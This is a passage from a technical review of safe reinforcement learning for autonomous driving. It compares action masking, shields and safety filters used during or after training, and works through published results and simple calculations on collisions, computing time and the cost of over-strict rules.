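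Orłowski (2024), in *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving*, compared rules imposed during training with the same rules added afterwards. The PPO agent had to reach a particular motorway lane within a set distance. One version trained with a program that limited the available manoeuvres and an adaptive cruise control that could override its speed. It reached the goal in 99.2% of test runs and collided in 0.4%. An agent trained and tested without these additions reached the goal in 98.6% and collided in 0.8%. When Orłowski switched them on for this second agent after training, its success rate fell to 97.8% and its collision rate rose to 1.2%.

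Orłowski concludes that training with the rules converges faster, but gives no step counts. The cruise control also took over part of the driving, so the agent had less to learn. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of blocking manoeuvres.

A rule check can also hold an agent back throughout training. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the Munich group's motorway method to town traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. They used about 5,000 scenarios recorded at three junctions in Aachen. In each, the agent took the place of a real car and had to reach that car's final position. It had a fail-safe manoeuvre and 63 ordinary ones, each combining one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the junction and one of seven accelerations.

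The check used by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff has two parts. The lane check covers the distance to the car ahead and the safety of lane changes. The junction check keeps the agent out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could reach in time to collide with it. They trained agents with both parts, one part or neither, for 500,000 steps each. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the goal in scenarios kept back for testing. The figures in brackets are collisions caused by the agent's car.

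| Safety check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The fully restricted agent caused no collisions, but its success rate stayed about 20 to 40 percentage points below that of the agent without safety checks throughout training. The gap barely changed, so nothing suggests that more training steps would have closed it. The lane check alone raised the success rate by about ten percentage points at two of the junctions and lowered it slightly at the third. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff take this as evidence that an agent learns better from fewer and safer actions. That seems right when the agent does not need the removed actions, but the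 junction check also blocked many moves it needed to reach its goal, and having fewer options to compare could not make up for that.

In this experiment, even the agent without safety checks had a mask that removed manoeuvres that made no sense, such as changing into a lane that did not exist. The comparison therefore measures only what the safety checks add.

### From steps to hours

A saving in steps shortens training only if the check is quick enough. Suppose a step takes time t without the check and the check adds time c. If the restricted agent needs a fraction 1/k as many steps, it finishes sooner only when

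c < (k − 1)t

De Cooman and colleagues' method needed a quarter as many training steps, so it would save computing time as long as the rule check took less than three times as long as the rest of each step.

The speed of the simulator matters as much as the speed of the check. Suppose a check takes 50 milliseconds and cuts the number of steps to a third. If each step takes 100 milliseconds without the check, the restricted agent trains in half the time, because 150/3 is 50, which is half of 100. In a fast simulator that takes 1 millisecond per step, the same check makes training take 17 times as long, because 51/3 is 17. In the motorway experiment of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, the restricted agent needed a third of the steps but 16 times the computing time.

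Action masking takes a lot of computing time because the program has to test every action before the agent chooses, including those the agent would never pick. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that this time grows in proportion to the number of actions. Testing 63 manoeuvres at 2 milliseconds each takes 126 milliseconds per decision. Action replacement can be much faster, because the program tests only the action the agent proposes and calls a fallback controller if that action fails. The computing time then stays the same however many actions there are. But the agent loses the chance to choose among the other permitted actions, so it may need more training steps.

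In set-based prediction, the regions that other cars could reach are the same for every manoeuvre the agent might choose, so the program can compute them once per decision and check each planned path against them. Even so, if the prediction takes 0.05 seconds, 500,000 decisions require about seven hours of prediction alone.

The urban agents with the full check took about 24 hours to train for 500,000 steps on a single processor thread, or 0.17 seconds per step including simulation and learning. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used several shortcuts to limit this time. The program first discards manoeuvres that make no sense on the current road. For example, this leaves 21 of the 63 manoeuvres on a single-lane approach to a four-way junction. The program normally repeats the check only every ten simulator steps (0.4 seconds) and does not consider new manoeuvres during a lane change.

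Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also simplified the safety test. It counts a state as safe only if the car has enough distance to brake, even when the car could escape by swerving. The only emergency plans it considers are braking to a standstill and accelerating out of the junction before braking. These simplifications save time but make the test reject manoeuvres that a fuller analysis might approve. They attribute the low success rate mainly to cautious settings. Their more thorough verification method might have helped, but it was too slow for reinforcement learning.

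Restricting actions adds almost no computing time when a formula gives the limits directly. The speed limit of De Cooman and colleagues requires one square root for each relevant car ahead, and because it defines a range, the program does not have to test individual speeds. The steering masks of Delavari and colleagues need only a comparison between positions on a list. A shield computed before training takes time only once, and the program can then look up the permitted actions. For action projection, the survey describes a method by Cheng and colleagues in which a neural network learns to predict the correction. The program applies the predicted correction first and solves the full optimisation problem only if the resulting command is still unsafe.

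Training on a real road cannot run faster than real time. If the agent makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, a check that finishes within that interval does not lengthen training, and each step saved shortens it by 0.4 seconds. A check that takes longer is useless, because the car has to act before it finishes.

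## Crashes during training, and behaviour once the rules are removed

A correct rule check prevents crashes from the first training step because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a simulated car that chose randomly among the permitted actions completed 10,000 simulations without a collision. An agent trained without the check crossed the road faster but did not meet the safety requirement. Raising the crash penalty did not solve this, because at a penalty of 5 the agent learned not to set off.

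Unrestricted agents can crash often while they learn. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a lane-changing agent had 129 collisions, in 8.6% of its training episodes, while the same agent with a safety supervisor had none. Yan and colleagues count training and test collisions separately. Their restricted agent had almost no training collisions in nearly all their tasks, which include joining and leaving a motorway.

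Crashes also don't necessarily stop once the agent has learned its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles next to lava in a grid world. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. De Cooman and colleagues' unrestricted motorway agents also never entirely stopped crashing.

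An agent that does not crash while the rules restrict its actions may not have learned to drive safely itself, so it also has to be tested with the rules removed.

### Lane changes in recorded motorway traffic

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff did this with agents trained and tested on 5.1 hours of traffic recorded at six places on German motorways. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. To create a task, their program replaces one recorded car with the agent's car. The agent has about 12.5 seconds to reach the spot where the replaced car ended up, while the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

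The reward is the same with and without the check. The agent gets 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision, with smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal and for being in the right lane. It also loses reward for driving closer than the safe distance, and loses more as the gap shrinks. The unrestricted agents therefore get plenty of feedback about safety, but only after they have done something dangerous.

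Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier steps, each with and without the set-based check. The unrestricted agents caused collisions and broke the safe distance during training, while the agents restricted by the check did neither. Early in training, the unrestricted agents changed lanes about five times per scenario and the restricted ones about once. All of them settled at roughly one lane change in every five scenarios. The original drivers had changed lanes once in every ten scenarios, so most tasks need no lane change.

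The restricted agents needed one million training steps and the unrestricted ones three million. However, a step took 5.46 seconds on average with the check and 0.112 seconds without it:

- With the check: 1,000,000 × 5.46 s = 5,460,000 s, or about 63 days
- Without the check: 3,000,000 × 0.112 s = 336,000 s, or about 3.9 days

These totals assume that the steps run one after another. Running several simulations in parallel would shorten both. Each restricted step took about 49 times as long as an unrestricted one, but restricted training used a third as many steps, so its total comes to about 16 times as long. Most of the extra time went on checking every manoeuvre instead of only the chosen one. For the totals to match, a restricted step would have had to take about 0.34 seconds.

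### Switching the check on and off after training

After training, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested all four agents with and without the check. They report that without it, the restricted agents' goal rates were 25% and 62% lower than those of the unrestricted agents, which works out to goal rates of about 70% and 36%.

| Agent | Check during tests | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
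| Unrestricted, LSTM | Off | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Unrestricted, feed-forward | Off | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Unrestricted, both networks | On | 0% | about 87% |
| Restricted, LSTM | On | 0% | 87.5% |
| Restricted, feed-forward | On | 0% | 75.4% |
| Restricted, LSTM | Off | 23% | about 70% |
| Restricted, feed-forward | Off | 27% | about 36% |

The restricted agents were safe only while the rule check was running. Once it was removed, they crashed about twenty times as often as agents trained without it and were much worse at reaching the goal.

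When the check was added to the unrestricted agents after training, they stopped colliding and reached the goal as often as the better of the two restricted agents. Their goal rate fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, so most of what the restricted agents lose in normal use seems to come from having the check active while driving, however the agent was trained. The paper's conclusion calls the restricted agents' ability to reach the goal comparable to that of the unrestricted agents. That is generous, since the restricted agents missed the goal in 12.5% to 24.6% of scenarios, compared with 2.9% to 5.0% for the unrestricted agents.

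These results give little reason to train with the check if the car trains in simulation and will always drive with the check on. Training without the check and adding it afterwards produced an equally good driver in a sixteenth of the computing time. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff see faster convergence as a reason to train with the check, but in their experiment it converged faster only when measured in steps. A car that trains on real roads needs the check from the start, because any training crash would be real. For a car that will later have to drive without the check, training with it was the worst of the options they tried.

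The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Each combination of network and training method seems to have been tested with only one trained agent, so the gap between 75% and 87% could be partly luck. The recorded cars also do not react to the agent's car, whereas a real driver might brake or make room when it pulls in. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff therefore left out collisions that the agent's car did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind. This is fair to an agent that is just driving along, but it can hide cases in which the agent braked for no reason and a real driver could not have stopped in time. Neither problem plausibly explains a jump from about 1% to 23% or more, because both affect all four agents.

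### What a restricted agent never experiences

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff attribute the collisions to gaps in the training data. The restricted agents never got into dangerous situations or received the large penalties that come with them, so they could not learn to avoid or escape such situations.

Suppose an agent trained with the rules is behind a lorry. During training it changed left only when the lane was free, and it earned a good reward each time, so once the rules are removed it may pull out in front of a fast car. It is then a few metres ahead of that car, a situation it never met in training. It also no longer has the adaptive cruise control that took over when the rules allowed no manoeuvre.

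The agent therefore doesn't know what a dangerous action leads to, or what to do when already in danger. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) shows roughly how much each gap contributes to crashes once the rules are removed. In its experiment, three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, and a safety filter based on control barrier functions corrected their commands during training. Robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. SAC rates commands that the robot proposed but never carried out, and it overrates the unsafe ones because the filter always replaced them with harmless ones.

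Gadipudi and colleagues then used implicit Q-learning, which learns only from commands the robots executed and never estimates the value of untried ones. Collisions fell to 8.0%. When they also trained the policy on artificial near-collision states, there were no collisions in this setting. Most of the failures here therefore occurred because the policy had not learned the harm that unsafe commands cause, but this does not explain most failures on a more crowded course. With sixteen robots instead of three, both algorithms led to a collision in every episode unless the training had included the near-collision states.

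Some evidence also comes from making training more dangerous. *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge* (2021) describes deep Q-networks that trained among erratic, collision-prone drivers in clogged lanes and avoided collisions better than agents trained in the simulator's ordinary traffic.

An unrestricted agent can later forget what it learned from crashing. As it improves, it crashes less, so its recent experience contains fewer crashes to learn from. For this reason, the method in *FAITH* (2026) keeps old unsafe and borderline steps in memory and uses them to train its safety filter.

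### The same test in a snake game

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a cross-test similar to the motorway one, using a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Each snake moves through a map of corridors and picks a new corridor at every crossing. It wins by eating all its apples before the other snake does, or by making the other snake crash by cutting it off. While the snake is in a corridor, the shield calculates how likely each choice at the next crossing is to end in a collision within a limited number of steps. In its strict form, the shield blocks every choice with a risk above 1%, or allows only the safest one if all are riskier than that.

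The most demanding test used a deep Q-network whose rewards encouraged it to attack the other snake, which requires getting close to it. Some agents also lost 100 points each time the shield blocked their choice, the same penalty as for losing a game. Könighofer and colleagues trained each agent for 270,000 steps, then had it play 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
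|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked choices | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked choices | 741 | 925 |

The pattern is the same as on the motorway, though less extreme. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, and all won fewer games once the shield was removed. With the shield on, how the agent had trained made hardly any difference. The gaps in the right-hand column are small enough to be chance. Wins are only a rough measure of safety, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly. But Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without the shield, and in these games the agent trained without a shield was best at avoiding fatal collisions.

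Adding a shield only after training does not always work. It can stop a competent agent from crashing, but it cannot make up for a task the agent never learned properly. In one of the game experiments, Könighofer and colleagues also trained a much simpler Q-learning agent, whose only input was the distance to the next apple. When tested with the shield, the version trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the version trained without it won only 54. A likely reason is that this agent could not tell a dangerous crossing from a safe one, so its many early losses taught it nothing useful about danger and interfered with what it learned about apples.

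Results for cars are also mixed. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a driving planner learned by imitating human drivers and received a rule-based fallback layer only after training. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased cases of overly passive driving by 29.5%. It worked even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving instead of the full 300. Orłowski's motorway agent, however, collided slightly more often when its rules and a cruise control were added only after training.

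### Penalties and invented crashes

If the shield hides the consequences of bad choices, one remedy is to penalize the agent whenever a choice is blocked. In the snake game, penalties raised the number of wins without the shield from 698 to 776 at best, still well short of 870. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the agent has trouble connecting the penalty with the danger, because the shield blocks choices that might lead to a collision only several moves later.

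The same idea worked much better for a car in CARLA. In a master's thesis from Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) trained deep Q-networks to follow other vehicles along a single lane. The agent picks an acceleration every 1.5 seconds. The shield calculates where the car would be at the next decision, assuming the vehicle in front has not moved, and blocks the action if the car could not then stop at least 10 metres behind that vehicle.

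Zoon tried two remedies. In the first, whenever the shield overrules the agent's preferred action, the program stores the action the car actually took, along with a made-up record in which the preferred action brought the collision penalty and ended the episode. The learning target for the blocked action is then the crash penalty, so the agent learns from the penalty without crashing.

The other remedy leaves the records alone and changes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Besides the usual squared error in the action values q, Zoon adds a term for blocked actions:

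λ Σ Oᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqⱼ)

Here Oᵢ is 1 if the shield would block action i and 0 otherwise, λ sets the strength of the effect and β its sharpness. The term is large when blocked actions have high values compared with the others. For example, if three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, the shield blocks the first, and β is 1, the term is 0.67λ. If training lowers the first value to −2, the term shrinks to 0.04λ. The rewards still depend only on driving, but the shield has to check every action at every step, whereas with the invented crashes it has to check only the preferred one.

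Zoon trained five agents for each method, over 1,000 episodes each, and tested every agent for 100 episodes.

| Training | Shield during tests | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, invented crashes | Off | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Shield, altered loss | Off | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Shield, no remedy | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Shield, no remedy | On | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| No shield | Off | 0.2 | 5.5 |

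The agents without a remedy had come to depend heavily on the shield, which was still overriding about one action in three at the end of training. Once it was removed, some of these agents happened to drive safely and others did not, with a standard deviation of 1.8 collisions per kilometre.

Once the shield was removed, the agents with a remedy did better than the agents that had learned from real crashes in the simulator. Zoon attributes this to the shield intervening more often and earlier than the unrestricted agent crashed, which gave the network more examples of danger.

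This is encouraging, but the task is very easy. With one lane and one vehicle ahead, whether an action is safe depends only on the car's speed, the gap and the speed of the vehicle in front. A network can learn the boundary between safe and unsafe actions almost exactly. In the snake game, danger depends on the positions of two long bodies and on what the opponent does next, which may be why penalties achieved less there. The test distance was also short, at most about 100 kilometres for each method. One of the training runs with the altered loss broke down numerically, and Zoon had to replace it with a new one.

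### Copying the check into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues train the policy to copy what the filter would do, instead of penalising it for actions it should not have taken. Their program generates situations in which robots are close to and heading towards each other, a wall or an obstacle. The filter computes a safe command for each situation, and the program trains the policy to reproduce that command. No robot has to be in danger, since these situations exist only as inputs to the filter and the network.

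A practical reason for removing the filter was that it needs the position and intended command of every robot, and its computing time grows quickly with the number of robots. For twenty robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6.

The method has a safety guarantee for robots that control their velocity directly. The barrier condition lets the safety measure h fall no faster than k times h. If the policy never exceeds that limit by more than ν, h never drops below −ν/k, so small copying errors do not add up over time. With k = 0.5 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot goes no more than 20 centimetres past the edge of the safe region. A safety margin wider than that rules out a collision. A car controls its acceleration, however, and the bound can then take up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues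 rely on measurements instead.

Robots that could sense only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter, each with one or three robots. An earlier method that adds barrier terms to the reward led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes on the same courses. The copied filter was less reliable in situations unlike its training. When sixteen robots used the policy trained with three, they collided in 7% of episodes on the hardest setting. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a car in traffic, where the filter would also have to account for the behaviour of human drivers.

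### Removing the check gradually

A programmer can also expose the agent to danger gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. At a probability of 0.95, for example, one unsafe choice in twenty gets through, and the agent experiences the consequences.

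Over 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield broke the safety rules an average of 3,153 times during learning, compared with 1,867 times for agents that lost their shield suddenly and 27 for those that lost it gradually. After learning, the counts were 1,023, 502 and 5, respectively. Only agents that kept the shield had no violations.

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, these agents did better than agents that never had one, unlike on the motorway. Two differences probably explain this. The grid-world agents kept learning after the shield was removed, while the motorway agents had finished training. The grid worlds also give rewards so rarely that many unshielded agents hardly ever found the goal, so starting with a shield taught agents something they would otherwise have missed.

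*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) uses a related method for a racing car that learns on the track. The filter ends the attempt when the car points too far from the direction of the planned line. The permitted angle grows a little after each completed lap and shrinks by the same amount after each breach of the track boundary, so the restriction loosens only as the car improves. A racetrack can have a run-off area for the remaining mistakes, but even 27 violations would be far too many on a public road.

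### Keeping the check for good

The simplest way to handle an agent's dependence on the safety check is never to remove it. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff conclude this for their motorway agents, as do Könighofer and colleagues for theirs. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may become dependent on its filter, but considers this no problem as long as the filter stays in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training with a permanent filter need not limit the agent's eventual performance.

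If the check is permanent, training with it may help. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training, so that the agent learns to choose actions that do not need correcting. On the motorway, this adaptation brought no visible benefit, since agents trained without restrictions did at least as well once they had the check. Adapting to the filter should matter more where corrections are frequent or abrupt.

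If a permanent check fails because a sensor breaks or the computer does not finish in time, the car has to rely on what the agent has learned by itself. When the check was removed, the motorway agents trained with it collided in about one in four scenarios, each lasting about twelve seconds. Agents trained without it would have collided in about one in a hundred. Invented crashes or a copied filter are therefore worth using even if the check is meant to stay on, because they give the agent some ability to avoid a collision when the check fails.

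## Rules that are too strict or wrong about the road

A car that always drives with its rule check on can take only the actions the check allows. It would lose nothing useful if the check blocked every dangerous action and no others, but real checks make two kinds of mistake. Some block a safe manoeuvre and leave the car standing behind an obstacle. Others allow a dangerous one because a sensor missed a pedestrian or another driver did something the engineer had assumed would not happen.

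### When a safety filter costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under ideal conditions, a permanent safety filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform. They start from the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. An action in one of these states is safe if every state that could follow is also in the set. A perfect filter always carries out a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe.

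With such a filter, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever actions it proposes. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place. The best policy it can learn, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety requirement. A policy whose value is within, for example, 0.1 of the best possible under the filter is also within 0.1 of the best safe policy's value.

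The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter carries out when the agent proposes a, the best value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the average over the possible next states. Suppose "hold speed" is worth 5, "change right" 4 and "slow down" 3, and the filter replaces the unsafe "change left" with "slow down". The four proposals are then worth 5, 4, 3 and 3. Their maximum is 5, the same as the maximum over the three safe actions. Since the filter removes no safe action and lets no unsafe one through, this equation has the same solution as the one for the best safe policy.

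The filter has to stay on after training for this to hold, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions that the filter turns into good ones. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible in a walled area. They first trained a fallback policy only to stay safe. One filter then simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could come to a stop. A simpler filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the robot was safe.

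Over five random seeds, agents with the simulating filter had no violations in 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. Agents with the network-based filter had some violations, but fewer than agents without a filter. Agents with either filter achieved final returns at least as high as those of an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the circle, the agent with the simulating filter also converged much faster and achieved a clearly higher return. The theorem does not predict a higher return, so the unfiltered agent had probably settled on a poor policy.

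These counts leave out the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps. That is 20 times the number of steps allowed for the first task and 13 times the number for the second, although the same filter can be reused for other tasks in the same surroundings. The robot's tasks were also much easier than driving, because the walls and pillars never moved and a robot that had stopped was safe.

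Traffic breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. A perfect filter has to cover everything that other drivers could do. If they can do anything, no state is safe, because another car can hit even a stationary one. Engineers therefore limit the behaviour they consider, as set-based prediction does using traffic law, and the filter is then perfect only for drivers who behave that way. Computing the largest safe set exactly is also infeasible. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous quantities, whereas Yan and colleagues' motorway agent receives 29 numbers.

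The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in the environment never change and that the state contains everything relevant. Rain can break the first assumption by changing braking distances, and a parked van can break the second by hiding a pedestrian. An engineer can add the road surface to the state, but then the car has to measure it. Finally, the theorem requires an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge, and the deep networks that driving agents use have no such guarantee.

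### What an over-strict rule costs

A filter that blocks some safe actions can lower the best achievable return, and a short calculation limits the damage. Let V\*(s) be the best value of a state without the rules, and Q\*(s, a) the value of taking action a and then driving as well as possible without them. Suppose the rules may remove the best action but always leave one that is at most δ worse:

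Q\*(s, a) ≥ V\*(s) − δ

Now consider a policy that always takes the best remaining action by this measure. It loses at most δ at the current step and then faces the same problem in the next state, where any further loss counts γ times as much. If L is the largest total loss from any state, then

L ≤ δ + γL, and therefore L ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

The best policy that obeys the rules does at least as well as this one, so the limit applies to it too. With γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 10δ, and with γ = 0.99 at most 100δ.

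The loss comes near this limit only if the rules reduce the reward at almost every step. If a rule causes a loss of δ once every 50 steps, starting now, the total discounted loss is about 2.5δ with γ = 0.99.

A rule that is too strict can stop the agent from earning any reward. For example, a broken-down lorry might block the car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line while the oncoming lane is clear. Passing the lorry takes five steps without reward, after which the car earns 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, passing has a discounted return of 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. If a rule bans crossing the solid line, the car can only wait, which earns nothing.

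Waiting for one step and then passing would be worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31, so δ is 0.59. But the ban also applies at every later step, so the car never gets past and loses the full 5.90, which matches the formula's 0.59/0.1. An engineer who judged the rule by the loss from one more step of waiting would underestimate the damage tenfold.

Neither more training nor a larger reward for making progress can help this car, because the agent never gets to try the manoeuvre it needs. The engineer has to change the rule, for example by allowing the car to cross the line when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and there is no oncoming traffic, or by ranking the rules so that some override others.

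The same ban does no harm if the lorry is only waiting at a traffic light and moves off after three steps. Waiting is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is more than passing, so a good driver would wait anyway. The exception therefore depends on whether the car can distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting in traffic.

An over-strict rule can also cause a crash. Suppose the lorry stops so suddenly that the car cannot brake in time but could still swerve across the line. Swerving is worth 5.90 as before, and a collision on this step carries a penalty of 20 and ends the episode, so the ban causes a loss of 25.90 in a single step. The formula's limit of 259 is far too high here because the loss occurs only once.

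### A stricter rule in simulated town traffic

Stricter rules do not always slow a car down much. In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks to choose manoeuvres on simulated roads with two-way traffic and traffic lights. The agents had to reach the correct lane for their route and get through a junction among 32 other vehicles. Liu and colleagues used a safety mask only during testing, not during training.

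The looser mask blocks lane changes when the car is moving slowly in the lane that leads to its destination. The stricter mask also keeps the car out of the oncoming lane and the cycle lane, much like the ban on crossing the solid line.

Liu and colleagues also varied how often the agent makes decisions. It normally waits a fixed number of steps between decisions. With variable timing, it waits briefly after deciding to keep its lane and longer after starting a lane change.

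| Time between decisions | Mask during tests | Success rate | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 83.0% | 5.97 |
| Fixed | Looser | 84.5% | 6.05 |
| Fixed | Stricter | 90.0% | 5.88 |
| Variable | Looser | 86.0% | 5.95 |
| Variable | Stricter | 90.5% | 6.11 |

With fixed timing, the stricter mask raised the success rate by 5.5 percentage points over the looser one but reduced speed by about 3%, which Liu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. With variable timing, the stricter mask improved both success rate and speed. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to more frequent chances to change lanes, which may also have helped the car keep up its speed without using the oncoming lane.

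The figures are medians over ten training runs, each tested on the same 100 episodes. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so speed differences of 3% or 4% could be chance. The other vehicles also had their own cruising speeds, so an agent that lost a chance to overtake was usually delayed rather than permanently stopped. On recorded motorways, the check used by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff hurt performance more. Their unrestricted agents reached the goal 8 to 10 percentage points less often once it was turned on.

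### Missing and late information

A rule check can test an action only against the objects in its input. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the check will not block a path that would hit that person.

Adding a check to a learned driver helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests when both can fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent proposes something dangerous in one of every 100 encounters with a pedestrian, and the check misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If these failures were independent, one encounter in 100,000 would go wrong. But if both programs use the same list of detected objects, and the list omits one pedestrian in 1,000, neither program can respond to that person. The failure rate is then close to one in 1,000, however good the rules are.

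Late information is easier to handle, because an engineer can put an upper limit on the delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a shield for this. The shield stores the last observation and the actions the car has taken since. From these, it works out every situation the other road user could have caused in the meantime, and it permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

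The amount of computation in a direct calculation grows exponentially with the delay, so the program starts with no delay and adds one step at a time. If the car cannot stay safe from some state with a delay of one step, it cannot with two either, so the program deletes that state before considering a delay of two steps.

In one of Cano Córdoba and colleagues' CARLA experiments, a car approaches a zebra crossing. A pedestrian can move one metre in any direction during each half-second step. A state is unsafe if the car is travelling at more than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead of it. The researchers deliberately underestimated the car's braking, setting it at 2 m/s², to allow for errors in the model.

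With these figures, a car at 10 m/s needs 24 metres and four seconds to slow to 2 m/s. A pedestrian could walk 8 metres towards it in that time, so with the 5-metre margin, the shield has to start braking when the pedestrian is about 37 metres away. If the observation is 1.5 seconds old, the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer than observed, so the shield has to start braking at an observed distance of about 40 metres.

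Computing time rose steeply with the delay, from 0.8 seconds with no delay to 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds, as it had for the shield for two cars at a junction. Cano Córdoba and colleagues made CARLA's standard driver more reckless to give the shields something to correct. The car never violated the safety requirement, although rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no permitted action. At the junction, the shields prevented collisions in every scenario but often switched on and off several times, because the worst case they were designed for did not happen.

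The shield's guarantee covers any behaviour of the other road user that the model includes, as long as no observation is delayed beyond the assumed maximum. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's thesis, says that the shield's behaviour is undefined when real traffic departs from the model. It also warns that the added caution can make a car less useful and cause its users to lose trust in it.

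### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield blocks any action that would be unsafe if a pedestrian stepped into the road, however unlikely that is. A probabilistic shield, like the one in the snake game, blocks only actions whose estimated risk is too high.

*Towards Responsible AI* describes a shield for a car that a reinforcement learning agent steers through a simulated car park. The shield permits an action if the chance of avoiding a collision over a limited number of steps afterwards is at least a fraction λ of the best chance any action offers. With λ = 0.95, an action needs a chance of at least about 94% when the best chance is 99%, but only 47.5% when the best chance is 50%. The shield therefore always permits at least one action, but it does not guarantee any fixed level of safety.

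The car uses a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and takes only actions that every shield permits. In principle, one shield could require the car to speed up while another requires it to brake. This did not happen in the experiments, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

Cano Córdoba compared this shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each simulated for 20 seconds. Average jerk was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield and 1.00 with the emergency brake, and the car used both pedals less with the shield. Its distance from pedestrians was about the same, at 4.07 metres with the shield and 4.20 with the emergency brake. The arrangements varied so much that most of these differences are smaller than one standard deviation. With both systems on, the emergency brake was active 8% of the time instead of 19%, but the car ended up further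 from its goal on average than with either system alone.

The thesis does not report collision counts, so the comparison is mainly about comfort. The shield also depends on accurate probabilities, but its simulated pedestrians change speed and direction at random every step, regardless of their previous heading, while real people usually keep walking in the same direction.

### Estimating other drivers' behaviour from data

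An engineer can replace guessed probabilities with observed ones, but a small sample can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a car has pulled into a gap of a certain size 100 times, and the driver behind has braked every time. The observed rate of failing to brake is zero, but with a standard 95% confidence interval, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If the rules allow a risk of 2%, a check based on the observed rate permits the manoeuvre, while a check based on the interval's upper limit blocks it until the car has made 183 attempts without a failure.

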